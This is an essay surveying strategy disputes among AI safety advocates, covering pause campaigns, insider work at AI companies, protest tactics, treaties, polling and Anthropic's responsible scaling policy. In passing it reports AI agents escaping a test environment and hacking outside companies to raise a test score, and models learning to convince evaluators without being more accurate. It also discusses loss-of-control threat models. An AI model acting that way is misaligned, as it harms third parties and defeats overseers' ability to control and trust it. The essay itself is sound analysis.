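# Strategy disputes among AI safety advocates who share the same aims

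## What safety advocates share and where they divide

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Twenty-five years ago it preoccupied a handful of people on internet mailing lists. The field now includes research teams at AI companies, policy institutes, protest groups and the foundations that fund much of the rest. The people who do any of this work are safety advocates. They agree that AI could become capable enough to escape human control, and that the result could be very bad, possibly killing everyone. They have never agreed on what to do about it. Some campaign for a halt and refuse to help build the technology. Others take jobs at the companies because they think careful people should be involved in building it. They also disagree about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download.

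### The feared harm

The disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. AI companies are the firms that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. More and more of these models work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human intervention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes such agents, and teams of them, in its definition of frontier AI.

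Advocates worry that AI systems lack alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A system can lack it even if no one means harm. Developers sometimes train a model on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

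This kind of error does little harm in a game, but safety advocates worry about it in a system that can hide what it is doing, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for the outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Most advocates also fear deliberate misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but they differ in how much weight they give each danger.

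In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to make loss of control possible. That judgement soon looked outdated. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People were still in charge, since OpenAI paused its model training in response, but researchers had previously seen such behaviour mainly in rudimentary forms in the laboratory.

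### The race

The usual explanation for why AI developers keep building what frightens them is that each company or country expects its rivals to keep building too. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company or country slows down alone.

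Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but that label may be slightly, and importantly, wrong. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so learning that a rival has stopped only makes carrying on more tempting. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If that is sincere, and the other developers feel the same, they lack only the assurance that their rivals would do likewise. But Anthropic also concedes in the essay that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, since whoever quietly continued could take the lead, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Whether the companies face a strict prisoner's dilemma probably depends on how well they can verify that their rivals have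 slowed down or paused.

Other advocates think a company should stop whether or not anyone follows, a position the blogger Scott Alexander has named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

### Who the advocates are

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the movement to a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later reversed that view, and the forum LessWrong grew up around his writing. People around him tend to want AI development stopped. A second group centers on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk since 2016. It also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.

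Safety advocates include policy groups like the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which organise open letters, and campaign groups like PauseAI and Stop AI, which organise protests. Others are researchers inside AI companies. Anthropic began in 2021, when seven senior employees left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leadership to take safety seriously enough.

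Safety advocates and AI builders overlap, and the people in these disputes generally know about one another's conflicts of interest. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor who gave them their first major funding. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

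### A test for shared aims

Disputes about strategy and disputes about aims can sound the same to outsiders. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether both sides would accept a verified global pause, in which every leading company and country halts and can check that the others have too. If both would, they share aims. They also share aims if both are trying to prevent the same catastrophe, whatever they think of pauses.

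Two of the campaigners' proposals would halt the development of superintelligence, but neither demands a permanent ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The halt would last until development could proceed safely. The Future of Life Institute's call, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

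Anthropic also says it would pause under a verifiable agreement. That promise is easy to make while nobody can verify a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. But it does help show that Anthropic and the campaigners disagree about how to act until such an agreement exists.

The second half of the test applies to people like the OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy. viemccoy signed "Pacing the Frontier" to reduce the chance of disaster, but added "I'm not in favor of stopping". The Decoder's article *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* remarked on how little the signatories agree with one another.

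People who think the danger is not real do not count as safety advocates here, because they have no stake in whether resigning from Anthropic or staying there does more to avert it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the claim that AI which improves its own software will turn into an autonomous, all-powerful system. The "effective accelerationists", a pro-technology camp that took shape on Twitter, treat catastrophic risk as a doomsday fantasy and consider delay the real harm. These doubts are not fringe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, although 77% also thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The survey predates the events of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

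AI ethicists are harder to classify. They study bias, surveillance and other harms that AI already does, and many of them hold what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the distraction argument, that talk of unlikely extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. People in both communities nevertheless supported a research moratorium in 2023, so the pause test, applied mechanically, would count ethicists as safety advocates. They still belong outside that group because their main dispute with safety advocates is over which harm deserves the effort, and evidence about strategy will not settle that.

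### Five choices

Advocates who share the same aims keep arguing about the same few choices. Each choice depends on at least one crux, a belief that, if a person changed it, would lead them to change their strategy too.

Anthropic is the standard example in the dispute over whether to work inside AI companies or oppose them from outside. Advocates who work from the inside try to reduce the danger by joining, advising or bargaining with the organisations that create it. In Justen's account of the case for this approach, only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research on the most advanced models, set standards that competitors feel pressure to match, and be believed when it warns of danger. Anthropic's critics, many of them close to Yudkowsky, see it as hypocritical and as one more company advancing a technology that could wreck the world.

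Advocates also disagree about whom to persuade. For most of its history the movement relied on experts talking to officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, credits that approach with Britain's AI Security Institute and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that even the most ingenious policy available under present politics would do almost nothing to stop AI, and that advocates must first change what is politically possible. The policy researcher Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to backfire because bad proposals would take it over and muddy the debate.

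Those who choose protest must decide whether to break the law. They agree on rejecting violence, which PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat. PauseAI also forbids its members to do anything illegal. But other causes have long used civil disobedience, and some people find polite protest frustrating. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had found a brief PauseAI demonstration too easy to ignore. His fast broke no PauseAI rule. Transformer expects the movement to split over acts that are non-violent but illegal.

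A movement can also choose between making one narrow demand and adopting a broad programme that covers copyright, jobs, privacy and data centres. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety, fears that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the others in a broad alliance, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI US has compromised by welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they support the group's own proposals.

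The last choice is whether developers should release a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. If the weights are open, anyone can download and run the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can modify it without restriction. Otherwise, the developer keeps them private and offers access only through its own service. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a public dispute over this in July 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models better equip people who defend against cyberattacks, and recruited OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta to sign a letter backing such models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Huang does not clearly share the aims of safety advocates. OpenAI seems closer to them, since it endorsed "Pacing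 the Frontier" within a week of the letter, which suggests that a company can worry about runaway AI and still favour openness.

### Infighting, factions and schisms

How far a disagreement has escalated matters as much as its subject. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, a review of research on social movements, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) criticize scholars for conflating several kinds of conflict.

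Infighting is open disagreement among people who stay in the same movement or organisation. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" led to a dispute of this kind, and nobody left a group over it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of Yudkowsky's early work, went through the letter clause by clause and criticised it for "softpedaling". He particularly disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", given that AI has the potential to wipe people out. Zvi Mowshowitz had praised the letter as masterfully worded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but he reprinted Soares's criticism at length, agreeing with parts of it and calling other parts too harsh.

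A faction is a rival group organised within a movement or organisation, and a schism is a formal break in which one group leaves or the others expel it. The early history of the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, includes both. Its more radical East Coast chapters wanted it to support abortion rights, but a conservative faction in Ohio did not. When the radicals won, the Ohio members walked out of a conference and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Within a few years the League also came to support abortion rights, but the two groups remained separate. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI was a schism of a sort, though in a company rather than a campaign.

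Infighting comes before factions and schisms but need not lead to them. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 protest groups and concluded that factional splits are associated with failure. His only measure of conflict was formal schism, as Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out, so the study doesn't show how infighting affects groups that stay together. People who cite it as proof that infighting kills movements are confusing infighting with schism. Some groups may also have split because they were already failing. Robert Benford, who sorted the nuclear disarmament movement's disputes into types, found infighting both "detrimental and facilitative".

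### The trouble with historical comparison

Safety advocates often draw lessons from history. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed public opinion on a trade embedded in the economy. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US sees a warning in climate change, which became a partisan issue in America. Even if both are right about their cases, neither case is necessarily a guide to AI.

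These cases are not a random sample. People remember abolition because it won. To learn whether a tactic works, one would also need to study the campaigns that used it and failed, and those that won without it, but people have forgotten most of them. Academic research only partly corrects for this. The literature on infighting relies on case studies, Ghaziani and Kretschmer note, and researchers usually choose movements that interest them.

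The causes of a movement's failures and successes are also hard to separate. Deborah Balser compared four American organisations, among them Students for a Democratic Society and the environmental group Earth First!, and found that outside conditions such as government infiltration, money and political openings did much to shape their internal conflicts. An organisation full of infighting can still collapse largely because of the police. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation and declared afterwards that it had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credits it with pushing the issue up the agenda, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. That may be right, but British energy bills were also climbing steeply within months of the protests, which would have made insulation popular anyway.

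AI safety differs from the older causes in ways that affect strategy. British abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade twenty years later, and took about three more decades to end slavery itself. Many AI safety advocates think they have only a few years. The inside strategy also lacks close precedents, since hardly any tobacco-control campaigners founded cigarette companies so that the most careful firm would lead the market.

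Historical cases are more useful for disproving general rules than for estimating odds. Ghaziani and Kretschmer provide a counterexample to the claim that a divided movement always loses. In Texas, moderate feminists got a hearing from a closed legislature partly because they could contrast their limited proposal with the radicals' sweeping one. A single case cannot show how often division helps, or whether it would help in a dispute about AI.

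## The case for campaigning to stop and refusing to help build

People who fear that someone will build an AI that kills everyone can try to build a safer one first, or try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. In late 2022, few safety advocates took stopping seriously. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that they should at least consider such an obvious option. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak highlights a double standard that Grace had noticed: people who thought it reasonable to try to build something like a god became oddly modest about trying to slow that work down.

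Four years later, several organisations support the idea. PauseAI campaigns in more than 15 countries for a treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one, and the Future of Life Institute collects signatures for a ban.

### The argument

The campaigners' case begins with how great they think the danger is. David Abecassis, who works on governance at MIRI, calls it "extremely reckless" to build AI more intelligent than all humans with anything like today's technical understanding. MIRI is close to certain that everyone would die, but the argument holds even with much less confidence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present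 course. Both endorsed a ban in September 2026, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026).

The campaigners also argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Engineers who write ordinary software can look for the faulty line and fix it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that AI developers do not write a model's behaviour. An automated process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and the behaviour emerges from them. MIRI infers that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they reach superintelligence, though it presents this as an intuition rather than a proof. The campaigners think that if everyone's life is at stake, developers ought to show that alignment will work, rather than leaving others to show that it will fail.

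Campaigners disagree with their friends inside the companies about what safety work there does. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some safety advocates still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them are running the same race. Campaigners think a conscientious employee can do harm in two ways. Safety research makes models more reliable, and so easier to sell. Employing people known for worrying about AI also reassures officials and recruits that responsible people are in charge, which critics call "safetywashing".

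The usual example of safety research that sped up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped develop it in 2017 as a step towards alignment, and five years later it helped turn a hard-to-control text predictor into ChatGPT. Christiano has replied that the companies would soon have reached the same point anyway, which is plausible, but nearly anyone working on a dangerous technology could make the same argument.

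Finally, the campaigners claim that the public already favours caution. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe concern about AI as widespread and almost entirely unorganised. If they are right, a movement mostly has to organise people who are already concerned.

### Refusing to help and expecting to win

People who campaign for a stop often hold both a moral belief that it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone and a strategic belief that a campaign can win a stop. The two beliefs are easy to confuse, but they need different defences.

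The moral case for refusing is older than AI safety. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research along faster. On a simple count of the consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this left something out, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not responsible for the other chemist's. Someone who turns down a job at Anthropic for this kind of reason need not believe that refusing will slow anything down, so evidence that lone refusals achieve little would not be a strong objection to their view.

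PauseAI relies mainly on the strategic belief. Da Rui and Fournes, who write for the international organisation rather than the separate PauseAI US, call a pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and say they would support a better instrument if one emerged.

A person can believe in campaigning to stop superintelligence without refusing to help build it, and vice versa. Cerón Uribe and Scholz wanted superintelligence banned by law while working for two of the companies closest to building it. Someone else could refuse to work at such a company and still think the campaign for a treaty is hopeless.

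Da Rui and Fournes list five things that a pause would need: visible public demand, agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and a movement able to exploit a sudden crisis. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about 3%. But they are surely not independent, because strong enough public demand would move politicians to act, and PauseAI is counting on that.

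Campaigning for a stop is a bet on fast growth from a low base. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023, and its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. Attendance at its British protests has doubled about every seven months, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. If that continued, attendance would grow from 300 to about 1,000 after a year and 3,000 after two, which is still a small crowd.

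*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an outside commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, grants that few serious people want to freeze all AI forever, but questions whether the world still has the political capacity to stop even frontier development. Da Rui and Fournes answer that this fatalism is self-fulfilling, since the belief that nobody can stop the race is a large part of why nobody tries. They note that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk and that a 2024 Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight, but they also acknowledge reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres.

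The reply seems about half right. Some developers race because they expect others to, and they might stop if that expectation changed. But companies also want money and governments want military advantage, and neither motive depends on fatalism.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The campaigners' demands have grown over time. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year, but no company paused.

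In October 2025 the institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence, which dropped the six-month period and the appeal to companies. It called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a varied group can agree on those two conditions much more easily than on who would judge whether they had been met, which the statement leaves open.

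In its treaty proposal, PauseAI (2025) calls for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would test models before release and decide whether to approve any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters (roughly, weights), which is very low, since GPT-2, a model from 2019, had 1.5 billion.

The treaty would also set a higher limit, above which developers could train a model only if they could guarantee its safety. A general-purpose model would exceed this limit if it had more than a trillion parameters, used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%, and PauseAI (2024) named GPT-4 as the limit in an earlier version of the proposal. The treaty would therefore limit new general-purpose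 models to roughly the capabilities of 2023, which many models that anyone can download have since surpassed.

PauseAI has wavered over who should pause first. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign an agreement. By 2025 it wanted a process that included the United States and China but that no single country could veto. In both versions it urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, while admitting that no country would keep up a pause alone for long. Da Rui and Fournes now describe the demand as "never a unilateral pause". PauseAI may have changed its mind, or it may have learned how much people worried about China dislike the idea of pausing alone.

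MIRI would restrict AI research as well as large training runs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would enforce both limits. Abecassis sees the signatories as a defensive coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI thinks some governments may join for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

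*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites three nuclear precedents: the separate agreements behind the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and the START arms reductions in 1991. Rivals can evidently agree to binding limits on a weapon they both fear, although these agreements spanned 35 years.

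Some advocates would accept a promise to halt later. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that countries including the United States and China agree to stop any potentially unsafe training once AI gets too close to loss of control. Governments could sign that more easily, since it requires little of them today. MIRI advises against waiting because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may get no clearer before it is too late. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment gives that worry some support, because governments might have disagreed about whether it was "too close" or just a security lapse that OpenAI had dealt with.

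Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the demand to the US Congress in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Anyone who evaded the ban could face 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

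The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill may cause trouble. It covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than outthinking all humans at everything, and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the definition. The bill would then require the new department to supervise their destruction.

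The pause also doesn't depend on what other countries do. The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American companies would stop first, which conflicts with PauseAI's current demand.

In September the Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, which improves its chances, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, would still have to sign it.

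### What the public has told pollsters

PauseAI says between 64% and 69% of Americans support a pause. The higher figure matches a YouGov poll from April 2023, days after the open letter, which asked more than 20,000 American adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Later that month, the research group Rethink Priorities put a differently worded question to about 2,400 adults and found 51% in favour and 25% against. If wording explains most of that gap, many respondents probably hadn't thought much about the subject before they were asked.

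The Future of Life Institute released its own survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the October 2025 statement. In the survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Adding those answers together gives a more striking figure, but it combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good.

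Transformer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. That 72% could include people who want only mild rules, such as warning labels on chatbots.

So the polls are decent evidence that few people object to caution, but they give little reason to think many would change their vote over it. Politicians seem to have noticed this. When PauseAI held a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked them for more public support.

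### Too much regulation or too little

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that sophisticated people in AI safety, who tend to worry about over-regulation and getting the rules exactly right, misjudge which mistake would be worse. Grace argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that clumsy regulation would very often just slow AI down, which wouldn't be a disaster if AI is the danger.

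Rough arithmetic supports this. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would end death on the day it arrived, which is an extremely generous assumption, a year's delay would mean the deaths of just under 1% of the people now living. Counting only those now living, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

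The arithmetic holds only if regulation reduces the risk, and bad regulation might not. A law could restrict the careful companies and miss the reckless ones, or use up legislators' patience on a measure that barely reduces the danger. Grace is right that mistakes will often amount to delay, but the people who worry about the details of regulation are mostly worried about other kinds of mistakes.

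### Whether a pause would ever end

Some opponents fear that a pause would last forever. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that progress in AI depends on steadily improving chips and huge investment. A pause would end the investment boom, and nervous investors would stay away, leading to a long AI winter. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive will die anyway.

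By the same arithmetic, a longer pause has to reduce the risk more to be worth it. About three billion people now alive would die over fifty years, so a pause of that length would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 40 percentage points to be worth it for the current population. MIRI would say that it does, but someone who puts the total risk at 10% could not, because no pause could then cut the risk by more than 10 points.

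Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop baffling, and likens it to a burning person refusing water in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, Grace argues, people will hardly forget about it, and it is odd to sacrifice so much to keep them from making the decision themselves. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also rejects the idea that AI must be built now or never. He and Soares would think it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, but they expect nothing good from building them in a hurry.

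These replies work well against the claim that a pause would last forever, but less well against the claim that it would last for decades. Even on wolajacy's account, chips keep improving after the investors leave, which implies a long delay rather than an end. But long delays do happen. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although plenty of people remembered that reactors were useful. The replies also fit some proposals less well than others. The Sanders and Casar bill has no date or test for lifting its ban on superintelligence, and PauseAI accepts that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment proves unsolvable.

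### Whether anyone could check

When Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training at a November 2026 conference, the technology founder Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

For now, Hodak's objection looks exaggerated. Frontier training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of firms control the supply. PauseAI proposes tracking the chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. These measures would be intrusive for the companies but would hardly affect anyone else. Scher acknowledges a harder problem, which is that inspectors who find a building full of chips must still work out whether the computing inside is harmless.

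The objection gets stronger as the pause gets longer. PauseAI expects better hardware and algorithms to keep cutting the cost of training until someone can build a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests limiting how powerful computers may become and banning the publication of more efficient training methods, a ban governments would enforce much as they enforce bans on illegal pornography. MIRI's restrictions on research would serve the same purpose. Enforcing such rules would mean monitoring what scientists write and what people run at home, which would make Hodak's phrase seem more accurate.

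How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how long alignment takes to solve. If it takes five years, inspectors in data centres may be enough. MIRI thinks alignment is very hard, so it has the most reason to expect a long wait and the most need for intrusive surveillance.

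## The case for working inside AI companies

Nobody has signed a treaty to stop AI development, and perhaps nobody will in time. Many safety advocates inside the companies would welcome a verified global pause, but they plan for a world in which development continues, where they think it matters a great deal who builds AI.

### What insiders hope to achieve

Insiders generally believe that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people help to make it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that because many organisations can build it, the danger depends largely on how carefully they train their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice.

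Advocates of working inside AI companies also think good safety research needs the strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were hardly capable of deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument for having access to frontier models, but a weaker one for working at the company that makes them, because a company can also give outsiders access.

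A careful company might also change how its rivals behave. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and his main example is competition for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He doesn't name a specific case, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where companies compete for a few thousand researchers.

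Finally, insiders can object at critical moments, often to plans that outsiders would never hear about. In the most dramatic attempt, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within a week. Even people with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may need their colleagues' support.

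Whether a careful company does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 15% if a careful one does. A careful company with a one-in-three chance of getting there first would lower the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But if it also sped up the field enough to add more than five percentage points to that risk, it would make things worse. Nobody knows how much a careful company would lower the risk or how much it would add by speeding up the field. The calculation also assumes that the careless companies would stop once the careful one had won, and they would have no obvious reason to.

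Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But he admits to a "real tension", because a company in the lead has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to lead its research, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the next year. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust.

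The inside strategy had an awkward beginning, because Amodei, then OpenAI's head of research, apparently decided that he could not change the company enough from within. He and his colleagues then founded Anthropic with a more ambitious plan to build the technology themselves, publish their safety methods for others to copy, and push for sensible laws. Amodei says the aim was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

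Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, although many employees dispute that anyone promised this. It has not stayed behind, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) describes it as the company winning the race.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic's main attempt to bind itself was its responsible scaling policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and then tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must put stricter safeguards in place. Under the original policy, it also had to stop training or hold back the model until it had done so.

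Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block material useful for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build these, which is believable because the deadline was tied to its next product launch. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months", though OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight.

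Tests have turned out to be a weak way to measure biological risk. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

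### The dispute of 2023

Many advocates disliked these policies from the start. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, complained that the name presupposed that scaling up could be done responsibly, and suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He also pointed out that Anthropic had never stated how large a risk it would accept. Others worried more that politicians would see less reason to stop the companies now if they heard that the companies had a policy for stopping when things got dangerous.

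Holden Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will not agree to pause today, but might agree that a company should pause if its model fails a particular test. He hoped this broader consensus would lead to regulation. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called RSPs "pauses done right".

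The choice affected where people worked as well as what they argued. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says advocates could have told officials that progress was already too fast and asked for limits on computing power. Instead, by the critic's rough estimate, 60% of the field's talent and funding went into developing tests and commitments based on them. Another participant thought this estimate was too high because so much work continued on understanding and reducing misalignment.

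### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, a change that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call its most significant update yet. The company no longer promises to stop if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

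Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the company "didn't really feel" unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's fuller argument that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

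Anthropic also said that no single company could put in place alone some of the safeguards it had expected to need. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that could keep the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights, but considers it "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewriting. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the escape clause in the 2023 version was narrow. It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly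 that catastrophe was imminent, which is a much higher bar than ordinary commercial rivals racing ahead.

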